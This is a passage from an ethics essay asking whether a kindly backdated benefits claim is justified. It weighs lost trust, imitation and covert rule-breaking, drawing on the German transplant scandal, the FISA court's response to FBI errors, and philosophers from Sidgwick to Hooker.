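More recent figures favour the explanation from reporting. Hospitals contacted the DSO 3,524 times in 2025, about 60% more often than in 2016, and the number of donors also rose. The consent rate did not rise, with families or patients agreeing in 40% of these cases in 2016 and in 36% in the first ten months of 2025 (DSO, 2025). The partial recovery therefore seems to have come from hospitals asking more often, and these figures show no sign that families gradually forgave the doctors. Distrust could still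 have contributed to the earlier fall in reporting, because doctors and nurses read the news too. Rehsmann mentions scepticism among hospital staff as one of the explanations people gave for the drop.

The best evidence that the scandal itself did some damage comes from Röck, Petersen and colleagues (2017), who looked at all 1,685 deaths at the University Hospital in Tübingen in 2012 and 2013 in *Effect of Organ Scandal on Corneal Donation Rate and Organ Donors*. Almost anyone who dies can be considered as a cornea donor, and a doctor there worked full time requesting corneas by the same procedure in both years, so a failure to identify donors is unlikely to explain any change. Cornea donors fell from 124 to 96, or from 15.0% of deaths to 11.2%. Organ donors fell from 12 to 8, but these numbers are too small to tell us much. The falsified records concerned livers, so if distrust explains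 the drop in cornea donors, it had spread to a kind of donation that the scandal did not involve. However, the study covers only one hospital over two years and has no comparison hospital unaffected by the news.

Specialists still disagree about how long the damage lasted. Zeybek, Le and colleagues, a group that includes several transplant doctors, write in *Organ donation in Germany* (2025) that trust in the system remains low, largely because key people involved in the scandal escaped prosecution. They give no data for that explanation, and they also report that about 80% of Germans had a positive attitude to donation in 2022. Englbrecht and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that confidence recovered quickly.

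The scandal probably reduced donations, but nobody knows by how much, and it would be a mistake to blame the doctors for the whole fall from 1,200 donors to 876. Even a small share of that fall would be a serious harm. If distrust accounted for only a tenth of the drop of 170 donors between 2012 and 2013, Germany lost 17 donors and, at the recent average of about three organs per donor, roughly 50 organs in one year.

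The benefits officer should not simply borrow this figure. The German public learned of many falsifications at several hospitals, by doctors who seemed to have something to gain. People might more readily forgive one false date if they believed the officer wrote it out of kindness. People considering donation can also refuse and lose little by it, but an office has to keep reading its officers' entries, so if it distrusted them it would check them.

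### The FBI's surveillance applications

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's response to false information from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is a closer parallel, because the court had to keep working with people it no longer believed. The court decides whether the FBI may secretly monitor people it suspects of acting for foreign powers. The suspect is not there to dispute the facts, so the judges depend almost entirely on what the FBI tells them. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign.

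In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported serious errors in all four applications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's order of 17 December, *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2019), describes some of them. FBI staff had exaggerated how much other evidence supported reports from Christopher Steele, an important source. They had also withheld Page's statements to an informant that he had never met two Russians, though the applications alleged that he had. Some of this may not have been deliberate. But according to Georgetown Law's summary of an earlier order, one FBI lawyer had altered an email from another government agency to say that Page was not a source for that agency. The court wrote that the lawyer apparently meant to mislead the agent who swore to the facts in the last application.

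The court's distrust spread in two stages. On 5 December it told the government to provide information about every matter the lawyer had been involved in, because his conduct had raised doubts about all of them. Twelve days later it wrote that the number of false and missing facts in the Page applications "calls into question whether information contained in other FBI applications is reliable". It gave the FBI until 10 January to explain under oath how it would make sure that every application was accurate, including those from agents who had nothing to do with Page. If any of the planned measures were not in place by then, the FBI also had to say why the court should believe the applications it submitted in the meantime.

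The inspector general, Michael Horowitz, wanted to know whether the problem was confined to one investigation. The FBI requires agents to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported on 29 other applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the files for four of them, and for three of those it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 all contained statements that their files did not properly support. They averaged about 20 such problems each, and the worst had around 65.

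Horowitz's staff had checked only whether the supporting documents were in the file. They had not looked for them elsewhere or judged whether the errors mattered, so their findings do not prove that the court was right to doubt everyone. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the Justice Department later told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material. In another 209 instances, the FBI eventually found the missing support in other records.

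A count of errors reveals little about honesty. The blog emptywheel's *The Scope of DOJ IG’s FISA Review* notes that the inspector general had found 8 problems of this kind in the first Page application and 16 in the last two renewals, fewer than the average in the other 25 applications, even though the Page applications caused the scandal. Their faults were largely omissions by FBI staff, and checking the documents behind each statement does not uncover omissions. The audit therefore showed that carelessness was common at the FBI, but it gave no reason to think that many agents were deceiving the court.

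The FBI's own reviewers had been finding similar mistakes for years. Horowitz looked at 34 internal reports by FBI and Justice Department reviewers, covering 42 applications, and counted about 390 problems, none of which the reports treated as material. FBI headquarters had not analysed these reports together, and the findings had little effect. The damage to trust therefore depends on who discovers a mistake and when. A mistake that a local reviewer notes in a routine report may do no damage, but the same mistake could do a lot if a judge read about it after a scandal.

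After the court lost confidence, the FBI had to inventory the files behind more than 7,000 applications, and at least 183 were missing or incomplete. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General warned that continued doubts about the FBI's accuracy could lead to restrictions on this kind of surveillance, or to the loss of the power to conduct it. The supporting files were a response to an earlier loss of confidence. The FBI introduced them in 2001, after the court complained about errors in 75 applications, and agents have had to compile them ever since.

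### How far distrust would spread from one officer

The FBI case suggests that 2,000 units is too high for a single false date. When the court considered one lawyer's conduct, it asked about the matters he had worked on. It questioned the whole bureau's applications only when it saw how often several people had made mistakes. Managers who reasoned the same way about the benefits officer would recheck his 100 files, for a total of 2 units, but not the files of the other 999 officers.

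A manager who finds one false date does not know how many others there are, and might recheck the whole office. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that discovery leads to this, and that otherwise managers recheck only this officer's files. The average loss from discovery is then about 202 units, and the officer's lie remains proportionate unless the chance of discovery is above 49%. If the chance of a full recheck is one in two, the lie remains proportionate only if the chance of discovery is no higher than about 9.8%.

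These figures still assume that the checking ends after a year, but judging by both real cases, it may not. German law now makes improper documentation of transplant patients a crime, and a committee instead of one doctor decides who joins the waiting list. These changes may be improvements, but a committee takes up more of doctors' time. If a full recheck of the benefits office became a ten-year routine, the harm would total 20,000 units, and a one in ten chance of that would bring the break-even point back down to 4.9%.

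The officer would find it hard to predict which of these reactions his managers would have. It depends partly on how many false dates they have already found, and he may not know whether his colleagues have also put false dates in their files.

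## Estimating the precedent: who will imitate, and how well they will judge

Some of those colleagues might put false dates in their files because he did. Bentham called this kind of risk "danger". To estimate it, the officer has to ask who would learn of his entry and what they would do next.

A precedent, in the legal sense, is a decision that others may cite as a reason for deciding the same way, while an example is something that others copy. If a manager openly accepts a claim that arrived a day late, the next family to miss the deadline by a day can cite that decision to ask for the same treatment. Nobody can cite the officer's backdated entry, because it helps the family only as long as it looks like every other entry. A covert deception therefore cannot be a precedent, and it can be an example only to people who learn of it. North could copy McFarlane's misleading letters, but he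 could hardly have cited them to the House Intelligence Committee to justify misleading it.

Judges are a slightly different case, because a judge who secretly departs from the law still has to publish reasons, which later courts can cite. But those courts will be citing the pretended legal reason, and may use it to decide cases the judge never had in mind.

### How one act can change a norm

Glover, who wrote about the bandits and the beans, also noticed that an influence on people can repeat and grow, which he called a spiral. Lisa Herzog (2020), in *Lying, Misleading, and the Argument from Cultural Slopes*, applied this idea to social norms. She calls a spiral that shifts a norm a "cultural slope", and thinks one can occur when people adapt their behaviour to what they take the norm to be, they can see what others in the group do, and the norm is fragile, meaning that writing it down does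 not stop it from changing.

Herzog expects to find these conditions in groups larger than a family but less anonymous than a crowd, such as villages, companies and public bureaucracies. Members of a family can ask each other to explain themselves, but officers in an office of 1,000 people notice many things they never get to discuss, so they have to guess at each other's reasons. They may also conform more than they would expect to. Herzog cites Solomon Asch's experiments of 1951, in which the rest of a group confidently called the shorter of two lines the longer one, and three quarters of the participants went along at least once.

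Herzog uses a case of art forgery to explain how acts and norms affect each other. After experts had accepted several of Hans van Meegeren's forgeries as Vermeers, they accepted more, because the supposed Vermeers now included some that looked like van Meegeren's work. There was still a fact about who had painted each picture, but no such fact lies behind a social norm, which consists of what people do and how others react. Suppose an officer sees three colleagues backdate claims and concludes that people here find it acceptable. If he then backdates a claim himself, he makes his conclusion a little more true and gives the next officer a fourth case to learn from. Once backdating by a day seems normal, backdating by a week may seem like a small step.

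The benefits officer is least likely to meet the visibility condition. Herzog thinks a lie to a dying person with nobody else in the room cannot start a cultural slope, and neither can a false date that no colleague notices. But a colleague who opened the post might notice, or the officer might tell a friend. Herzog also points out that people watch leaders more closely than others, so a supervisor who backdates a claim probably does more to change the norm than a junior officer who does the same. A flagrant violation can instead strengthen the norm if it shocks colleagues into enforcing the rule.

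The same mechanism can also improve norms. Herzog says that members of a community can gradually encourage one another to do the right thing. An officer who takes every hard case to his manager and argues for an exception might start this kind of improvement, since colleagues could see both what he does and why. Covert deception is badly suited to this because it hides the reasons. The officer who falsified the date chose carefully which family to help, but the file doesn't show how he chose. A colleague who finds out sees only a false date and a payment, so he can copy the deception without the judgment behind it.

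Herzog's own aim was to explain why, when deceiving someone is justified, it can be better to mislead them than to lie. "Do not lie" is a clearer rule than "do not mislead", so breaches of it are easier to notice and weaken it more. This might favour an official who gives a committee an evasive answer over one who gives a false one, but it does not help the benefits officer, who has to write down one date or another. Herzog also admits that these processes are hard to predict and that other moral considerations can outweigh them.

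### How much people copy

Imitation is difficult to measure because people choose whom they associate with. If dishonest employees gather at a lax firm, dishonesty there will look contagious even if nobody has influenced anybody. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, dealt with this by studying 483 mergers of American financial advisory firms between 1999 and 2011. When two firms merge, they combine their branches in cities where both have one and leave the others as they were. Advisers who used to work for the same firm therefore meet different new colleagues, or none, depending on their city.

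Dimmock and colleagues compared advisers within the same merged firm, so differences between firms could not explain the results. Advisers were more likely to commit fraud in the three years after the merger if their new colleagues had a history of it. The effect was stronger between advisers of similar ages or the same ethnicity. When two branches combined, advisers from the larger branch influenced those from the smaller one more than the other way around.

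*Research: How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, a later summary of this research, reports that advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if they met a new colleague with a history of it, which implies that each case leads to another 0.59 cases on average. That total would result if each case directly prompted about 0.37 more, each of those prompted another 0.37, and so on.

These advisers were cheating their own customers, often to earn commission, so the figure may not apply to people who deceive an institution out of kindness. Kind deceptions could spread less, because they bring no profit, or more, because people can copy them with a clear conscience. In the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Team Building and Teamwork*, the researchers say that honest employees rarely improve dishonest ones and that bad behaviour appears easier to learn from colleagues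 than good behaviour.

### Brand-Ballard's lawless judges

Someone who departs from a rule for a good reason may hope that his imitators will have good reasons too. In *Limits of Legality*, Jeffrey Brand-Ballard (2010) considered what judges should do if they cannot count on this. He wrote about reasonably just legal systems whose laws sometimes require clearly unjust results. Most lawyers think that judges must apply the law even then, except perhaps when the injustice is extreme. Brand-Ballard argued that judges may also depart from the law to prevent moderate injustice.

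Jeffrey Goldsworthy (2011), in *Should Judges Covertly Disobey the Law to Prevent Injustice*, sets out an argument about imitation before criticising it. Goldsworthy calls judges reliable if they are good at telling when the law's result is unjust, and unreliable if they often get it wrong. "Reliable" refers here to moral judgment rather than honesty, since these judges may hide their departures from the law. If only reliable judges departed from the law, their departures would nearly always prevent an injustice. But unreliable judges may follow their example and depart from the law in cases where its result was just. Brand-Ballard called this mimetic failure. He thought that a departure which would be justified on its own is unjustified insofar as it contributes to an overall increase in unjust results.

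Above some level of deviation, therefore, mistaken departures become too frequent for the sound ones to make up for them. Brand-Ballard called this level the deviation density threshold. Its position depends on how the harms are compared, so someone who thinks a mistaken departure is much worse than a missed chance to do justice will set it lower. In his view, the best pattern of decisions comes close to the threshold without going over it.

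Reliable judges can help keep the system below the threshold through what he called selective optimization. They depart from the law in some cases where it is unjust and apply it in others, depending on how they expect their colleagues to respond. As a result, a judge might have to impose on one person the same injustice he spared another, only because too many judges have recently departed from the law.

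Brand-Ballard wanted judges who depart from the law to do so secretly, because a judge who admitted it might be replaced by someone less reliable, and the admission would encourage imitation. He suggested that such judges write narrow opinions, because a false legal argument is easier to expose when it rests on a broad principle. Judges almost never admit to departing from the law, so the advice to keep it secret is mostly unnecessary. Goldsworthy mentions one exception, J. Anthony Kline of the California Court of Appeal, who openly refused to obey the law.

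Brand-Ballard concluded that a judge who departs from the law once to prevent an injustice seldom does wrong, as long as judges in general respect the law. This would reassure the benefits officer if he knew that few of his colleagues were falsifying dates. But he probably can't know, because any who do are hiding it as carefully as he is. Secrecy limits imitation, but it also keeps everyone from finding out how close they are to the threshold.

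### Goldsworthy's reply

Reviewing Brand-Ballard's theory, Macfarlane (2010) described its central claim as nuanced and carefully limited, but found problems with its rules for deviating while protecting the rule of law. Another reviewer, Goldsworthy, explained in more detail what could go wrong.

He imagined a legal system in which most judges are either liberal or conservative. Each group thinks its own moral judgment is more reliable than the other's and sometimes better than the legislature's. The argument doesn't depend on which group is right, or on whether either is. If Brand-Ballard addresses his advice to reliable judges, all the judges in both groups will think he means them.

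Goldsworthy also doubted that judges could keep their departures from the law secret from the people who matter most. A complicated false argument might deceive the public, but other judges and legal academics read published reasons closely, and a judge's assistants often know how the judge reached a decision. So each group of judges would probably notice if the other began departing from the law more often. Its members might then expose the other judges publicly, or depart from the law more often themselves to avoid being taken advantage of. The first group would notice this too and might go further still. Goldsworthy thought that police officers and soldiers might eventually ask why they should obey laws they disagree with if judges do not.

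Retaliation is a different danger from mimetic failure. Brand-Ballard's unreliable judges follow a colleague's example because they think they are doing the same thing, while Goldsworthy's judges retaliate against opponents. Secrecy may work fairly well against imitation by strangers, but it works badly against retaliation, because the opponents most likely to retaliate are professionals who read the judge's work looking for faults.

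The benefits office could also have rival groups. Suppose some officers think the rules are too harsh, while others think many claimants are cheating. A strict officer who learns that his colleagues are backdating claims might start postdating them, entering a later date than the true one so that the office refuses families he considers undeserving. He would be using the same method as the benefits officer and might be just as sure that he was preventing an injustice.

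Goldsworthy's last objection is that no judge could gather enough information to predict mimetic failure, lost trust in the courts and damage to the rule of law. He suggests that judges who want to avoid risk might therefore deviate from the law only in cases of extreme injustice. The lack of information is a serious problem, but it also affects people who want judges never to deviate. They too must be guessing how much imitation there would be, unless they think deviating is wrong whatever its effects.

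Goldsworthy conceded that covert departures are less dangerous in some circumstances. Lawyers of all political views in the British Commonwealth have long supported judges who resist "ouster clauses", laws that stop courts from reviewing government decisions. Because no rival group objects, there is little risk of retaliation. Public confidence in judges might even grow if people knew that they occasionally prevent clear and extreme injustice, as can happen when a jury refuses to convict someone in an oppressive prosecution. Goldsworthy also admitted that judges have always used subterfuge at times and the rule of law has not collapsed. That history is evidence against the idea that a few departures inevitably lead to many. But most judges in the past presumably believed that they had to apply the law, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if judges came to accept Brand-Ballard's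 theory.

### The estimate for the benefits office

Even a rough calculation can show which facts the officer most needs. Suppose that each falsification known to colleagues prompts 0.5 more on average, and that colleagues learn of those too. The officer's entry then leads to

0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1

further falsification in total. If the imitator judges as well as the officer did, his falsification is worth +98, like the original. If he is mistaken it is worth −150, which might represent a strict officer who postdates an honest family's claim, so that they lose both their home and support to which they were entitled. When a share *m* of the imitations is mistaken, the example is worth

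98(1 − *m*) − 150*m* = 98 − 248*m*,

which reaches zero when *m* is about 40%.

| Share of imitations that are mistaken | Value of the example |
|---|---|
| 20% | +48 |
| 40% | −1 |
| 50% | −26 |

Each mistaken imitation does more harm than a sound one does good, so the example starts to do more harm than good before half the imitations are mistaken. If the harm and the good were equal in size, the break-even point would be 50%.

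A harmful example does not by itself make the officer's lie disproportionate, because the 98 units from his own case still count. If half the imitations are mistaken, his total is 98 − 26 = +72. With only one further falsification to consider, about 79% of imitations would have to be mistaken before the example cancelled out the good he did.

This result depends on the rate of copying. If each known falsification prompted 0.8 more instead of 0.5, the officer's entry would lead to four further falsifications. With half of them mistaken, the example would be worth −104, slightly more than cancelling his 98. At a rate of 0.9 there would be nine further falsifications, and at a rate of 1 the chain would continue until no officers were left to copy it or somebody stopped it. The figures for financial advisers suggest a lower rate than any of these, with 0.59 further cases in total, but even a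 reliable estimate for advisers could be badly wrong for an office where people feel strongly about the rules.

The officer can estimate how well his imitators would judge by looking at how his colleagues use the discretion they already have. If an appeals body often overturns their decisions, he should expect many of their falsifications to be mistaken too. He should also consider who is likely to find out about his own. One careful colleague is a much smaller risk than a group of officers who already want an excuse to ignore the rules.

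Averages can be misleading here, because the first people to break a rule probably have better reasons than those who follow once it has become normal. Suppose that 20% of the first ten falsifications in the office are mistaken, and 50% of the next ten. The first ten do 484 units of good and the next ten do 260 units of harm. Together, the twenty still do a net 224 units of good, and only 35% of them are mistaken, so the practice looks beneficial overall even though the office would have done better to stop at ten. An officer deciding whether to falsify a date needs to consider the people who would copy him, who may judge worse than those who have done it so far.

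These figures leave out the harm to trust if managers discover the imitators. If each imitator has a 10% chance of discovery, and discovery causes an average loss of 202 units (the earlier figure for a one in ten chance of a full recheck), then each imitation, sound or mistaken, carries an added expected loss of about 20 units. The share of mistakes at which the example turns harmful then falls from 40% to about 31%. The true loss could be higher, since managers who keep finding false dates are more likely to recheck the whole office. The calculation also assumes that colleagues learn of the officer's entry. If there is only a one in four chance that any of them will, the example's expected effect, good or bad, is a quarter as large.

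### Responsibility for what imitators do

The officer might object that he should not have to count a home lost through another officer's false entry, because the other officer made that choice and it was the wrong one. Just war theorists debate the same problem. They ask whether the harm a war causes is out of proportion to the good it achieves, and part of that harm often results from other people's free choices.

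Thomas Hurka (2005), in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, describes a case quite close to imitation. A country defending itself against its eastern neighbour knows that if it succeeds, its western neighbour will see how useful an army can be and expand its own, which will lead to an arms race and eventually to a war further west. Hurka thinks nobody would condemn the country for defending itself. Many people would say that responsibility for the later war belongs to those who fight it, or at least that the war is too remote from the first country's choice to weigh heavily against it.

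But he finds it more persuasive to count such consequences against an outsider who intervenes than against a country under attack. The officer is more like an outsider coming to someone's rescue than someone defending his own home, so he has a weaker claim to ignore what others will do as a result.

Hurka rejects the view that another person's wrongful choice always removes our responsibility. If it did, he says, NATO could have gone to war over the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 without counting the nuclear war that might have followed, because the Soviet Union would have been wrong to resist. He is less sure about the opposite view, that we should count all the resulting harm in full. It seems odd to him that the deaths of suicide bombers should count fully against the country they attack. He describes several ways of giving such harms reduced weight and leaves open which is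 right.

Jeff McMahan (2011), in *Proportionality in the Afghanistan War*, argues that harm we provoke others into doing should count in full, discounted only for the chance that it will not happen. He imagines two equally effective ways of achieving a just aim. One would kill some innocent people as a side effect. The other would kill nobody directly but would certainly provoke the enemy into killing a larger number. McMahan thinks we should choose whichever leads to fewer deaths, which would not always be right if provoked deaths counted for less. His example is convincing when the provoked deaths far outnumber the others, but then it rules out only a steep discount. To rule out a small one, the two numbers would have to be close, and people's intuitions are probably less firm in that case.

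The main objection to McMahan's view is that it makes decent people vulnerable to blackmail. Someone who credibly threatened to kill millions whenever anyone opposed him could make it disproportionate to resist him at all. McMahan accepts that evil people can have this power, but replies that defying them may do further good by deterring other blackmailers. The objection has much less force against counting imitation, because the officer's colleagues are not threatening to falsify dates to control him. A milder version of the problem remains, because the worse his colleagues' judgment is, the less the officer may do for the family. He might reasonably resent having to refuse them because other people are careless.

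The choice of view can reverse the result. The table below applies three of them to the one further falsification in the office.

| Weight given to harm done by mistaken imitators | Value if 20% are mistaken | Value if 50% are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Full | +48 | −26 |
| Half | +63 | +12 |
| None | +78 | +49 |

All three rows give the officer full credit for the homes that sound imitators save. Hurka would allow this in principle, since he counts good effects that depend on other people's good decisions. But he also holds that only benefits contained in a war's just aims can help justify it, so ending a recession would not count. If we applied this limit strictly to the officer, who set out to save only one home, his imitators' mistakes would count but their successes would not. The example would then be worth −30 with 20% mistaken and −75 with 50%, at full weight. That is probably too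 strict, because saving other families' homes is much closer to his purpose than economic growth is to the purpose of a war. Still, an officer who counts the good his imitators do but not the harm needs to justify the difference.

Saba Bazargan (2012) argues in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism* that the right discount varies from case to case. He agrees that we should usually give less weight to harm that others choose to do, but not when we have a special duty to prevent it. In his example, the police free and arm a murderer because she is likely to kill a more prolific one. Bazargan thinks the police should give the deaths of the people she goes on to murder as much weight as deaths they had caused themselves as a side effect. He applies the same reasoning to an army that occupies a country and so becomes responsible for protecting its civilians. Counting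 the harm fully does not excuse the person who commits it, since he holds that responsibility is "not zero-sum".

On this view the officer's position in the office matters. A supervisor whose job includes preventing false entries should count his imitators' mistakes in full. An ordinary officer has a duty to keep his own records accurate, but less clearly a special duty to keep his colleagues honest, so Bazargan's argument might allow him some discount, though probably a small one. The war cases that most favour a discount involve people who act with no moral excuse, such as suicide bombers, whereas an unreliable officer who copies a reliable one may sincerely believe he is helping.

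Dimmock and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about punishment. They argue that the penalty for an adviser's fraud should reflect its influence on other advisers as well as the harm to his own clients, because a penalty that ignored this influence would deter too little fraud. This economic argument does not settle how much of the blame belongs to the first adviser. But someone who is still deciding whether to deceive needs to know how much harm will follow, and a family that loses its home to an imitator's mistake loses just as much however we divide the blame.

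## Deceptions that are never discovered

If the officer could be sure that nobody would ever discover that the date was false, he could ignore nearly all the harms estimated so far, and his balance would go back to +98. Managers would have no reason to distrust him, and colleagues wouldn't know of a deception to copy.

Undiscovered deceptions raise a serious objection to relying on harms to trust. Suppose that managers who found the false date would recheck the whole office, at a cost of 2,000 units, and that the chance of discovery is 6%. The officer's balance is then 98 − 120 = −22, and he should refuse the claim. But if he shreds the envelope with the true postmark, which is still on his desk, and the chance falls to 1%, the balance rises to 98 − 20 = +78. He has made a disproportionate lie proportionate by destroying evidence. By the same reasoning, he should also mislead the auditors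 if he can hide that too, and skilled liars are permitted to lie more often than clumsy ones. Counting harms to trust was supposed to favour honesty, but it seems to count only against careless lying. Brand-Ballard relies on much the same reasoning in advising judges to depart from the law covertly.

### Sidgwick on secrecy

Sidgwick accepted much of this in *The Methods of Ethics*. He gave two utilitarian reasons against lying: a lie harms the person it misleads, and it weakens people's confidence in each other's word. He thought neither reason counts against lying about one's vote in a secret ballot. Misleading the questioner is useful, and if people stopped believing such answers, the ballot would only become more secret. Since every voter can reason this way, the exception is a more detailed rule that everyone could follow.

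The case is harder when an agent thinks his act is right but would not want others to do the same. Sidgwick denied that an act must be harmful because many acts like it would be. An army crossing a bridge might break it, but nobody concludes that a single traveller endangers it. He agreed with Kant that whatever is right for one person is right for everyone in the same circumstances, but he counted the agent's belief that few people will imitate him as one of those circumstances. In his chapter on veracity, Sidgwick required the agent to know that others do not generally accept his maxim, and to have "a reasoned conviction" that his act will do little to change this. The permission therefore stops applying once many people act on it, because nobody can then keep that conviction.

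Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do secretly what would be wrong "in the face of the world". He knew that most people would reject this view, and he thought their rejection useful, because social disapproval cannot restrain acts that nobody hears about. He also held that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

Sidgwick's argument works against anyone who infers that one hidden lie must be harmful because general lying would be. But he expected the permission to apply only rarely, and compared lying with celibacy to explain why. Universal celibacy would end the human race, yet people may choose it freely, because the desires that lead others to marry do not depend on thinking celibacy wrong. Reluctance to lie, however, is a moral feeling, and Sidgwick expected it to fade if people came to see lying as legitimate. The benefits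 officer relies on his colleagues to keep believing that what he is doing is wrong. Sidgwick thought nobody could justify such a private exception in a community consisting only of enlightened utilitarians, because nobody would have grounds to expect others in the same position to act differently.

### The general, the surgeon and the colonial governor

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argue that his conclusion follows from act-consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has better consequences.

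One of their examples (also in the article's Polish translation, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, 2013) is similar to the benefits officer's case. A soldier admits that he deserted in battle, for which the only penalty is life imprisonment, and begs for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two people know, and the general can trust them. He gives the soldier duties behind the lines, orders him to say nothing, and has the records destroyed. The army would fight less well if soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, so the general would be wrong to do this openly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think he may be right to do it secretly.

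They apply the same reasoning to a surgeon who could kill one patient unnoticed and use his organs to save four others. They accept that this would be right if secrecy were perfect and the surgeon were disciplined enough not to go on to riskier killings. They think it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider it, because real surgeons can't know in advance whether these conditions hold.

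Other philosophers, including John Rawls and Bernard Gert, hold that moral principles have to be public. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that we can't settle by definition whether an act may be right when it has the best results only if it stays secret. They seem to be correct, because a general deciding whether to spare a deserter learns nothing useful from being told that the word "morality" applies only to public codes. Their examples are less convincing as guides to real decisions, because they assume the facts that a real agent would find hardest to establish. For example, the general's secret lasts only as long as the soldier, the witnesses and the officers who destroyed the files all keep quiet.

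Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, called Sidgwick's outlook "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to colonial rule. It divides people into those who understand the theory and those who follow the rules without knowing their purpose. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that this is dangerous, since governors who discuss their plans only with each other tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best, but they deny that this danger makes every secret exception wrong. The comparison fits the benefits officer only in part, because he is deceiving people who have power over him, though he too is deciding how much harm others should bear without hearing from them.

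Another of Williams's objections is more troubling for the officer. Utilitarians value honesty for its results, but it produces those results only if honest people care about the truth for its own sake. Some later utilitarians, such as R. M. Hare, expect the same person to think about what honesty is for in calm moments and simply be honest the rest of the time. Williams thought this would require a kind of willed forgetting. An officer who has decided that a date need not be accurate if nobody will check it may find it hard to keep caring about the dates in his other 99 files. Williams gives no experimental evidence for this psychological claim, and some people may well be able to keep the two ways of thinking separate.

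### Publicity and blame

Brad Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, thinks an act is right if it is allowed by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. His *Publicity in morality* (2010) defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for teaching openly and for justifying one's conduct to others. Bok's publicity test applies a similar requirement to a liar's reasons. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016), Hooker asks how much confidence we would have in others if we knew they felt permitted to lie whenever they could convince themselves that it would do more good than harm.

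Most of us would have very little confidence. But Hooker is asking about a permission we know of, and we would keep our confidence if it stayed secret. His question is therefore a much stronger objection to teaching people that they may make secret exceptions than to one person quietly making one.

His argument about blame does apply to that person. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had written that if someone rightly breaks a rule in secret and bad luck exposes him, he should sometimes face public hostility, so that others do not conclude that the rule has lapsed. On this view, the office might be right to punish the officer for doing the right thing. Hooker thinks this conflicts sharply with our conviction that people should be blamed only when their conduct warrants it. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) answer that blaming is an act, which we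 should judge by its consequences, and that our feelings about blame developed before anyone could ask about its long-term effects.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek had said that we should reproach ourselves when we have done wrong. But Hooker described a paralysed, dying man whose self-reproach could no longer help anyone, and they conceded that he might as well think about something pleasant. A guilty conscience is the only punishment an undiscovered liar faces. On their revised view, even a liar whose secret did great harm should feel guilty only if his guilt would do some good. Someone who trusts ordinary intuitions about guilt will see this as a reason to reject act-consequentialism, but Singer and de Lazari-Radek think we should doubt those intuitions instead.

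Hooker can't rule out secrecy completely either, because he allows people to break rules to prevent a disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine an army whose soldiers would run from the slightest danger unless they had learned never to leave their posts. One soldier, much cleverer than the others, correctly sees that his post is hopeless and escapes, and a television crew asks him why he left. A truthful answer would undermine the rule that protects the country, so he may have to lie to prevent a disaster. The benefits officer could try the same defence if it counts as a disaster for a family to lose its home.

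Another objection to secret morality is about evidence. Any moral theory places burdens on people, and those who bear them usually know best how heavy they are. They can be wrong, but a theorist who never asks them lacks evidence he needs. Some critics conclude that the whole theory must be open to everyone who lives under it, since a complaint about a burden could be a reason to revise any part of it. That doesn't follow, because we can ask people about their burdens without telling them which theory we hold. But the officer does lack this evidence. He put the immediate harm of his lie at 2 units, and he cannot ask his managers whether that is right without revealing the lie.

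### What a hidden lie still costs

These arguments do not show that undiscovered lies are always wrong. But the objection also assumes that an undiscovered lie does almost no harm, which is doubtful because a lie can damage reliability as well as trust. If the officer hides the false date, the managers' trust survives but the date is still false, so the officer can make the office's agents less reliable without anyone noticing.

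People may keep making decisions based on the false record. When the family renews its claim, another officer will see that it filed on time before and may not think to send a reminder. This harm is small, but in other cases it could be large. In the German transplant scandal, a patient who lost a liver to someone with falsified records lost it whether or not anyone found out. If the benefits office paid claims from a fixed fund, paying one family might leave another with nothing. The immediate harm from the lie would then be closer to 100 units than to 2.

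False dates also distort the office's statistics, which can keep a bad rule in force. Suppose 40 families in serious trouble file a day late each year, and managers will introduce a grace period the year after they see at least 30 refusals for lateness. If the officers record every date truthfully, 40 families lose their homes in the first year and none after that. If the officers backdate 20 of the claims every year, the managers see only 20 refusals and keep the deadline, so 20 families lose their homes every year.

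| Years passed | Homes lost in total with true dates | Homes lost in total with 20 claims backdated each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 40 | 100 |

From the third year on, the officers' well-meant deception has led to the loss of more homes than it has saved, even though nobody has discovered it. It is uncomfortable to refuse a family partly so that its case will appear in the figures. But the families who will lose their homes in later years, whom no officer has met yet, matter as well.

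How much of this harm one officer causes depends on what his colleagues do. If they have already backdated 20 claims, the managers will not see 30 refusals whatever he does. If they have backdated exactly ten, his entry lowers the number of refusals from 30 to 29 and delays the grace period by a year. If the officers backdate eleven claims again the next year, 29 families will lose homes that the grace period would have saved, a loss of 2,900 units. A 1% chance of being in that position is an expected loss of 29 units, which reduces his balance from +98 to +69. The balance reaches zero at a chance of about 3.4%. He could reduce the harm by telling his managers that the deadline is hurting families, but they might check his warning against figures he has helped to falsify.

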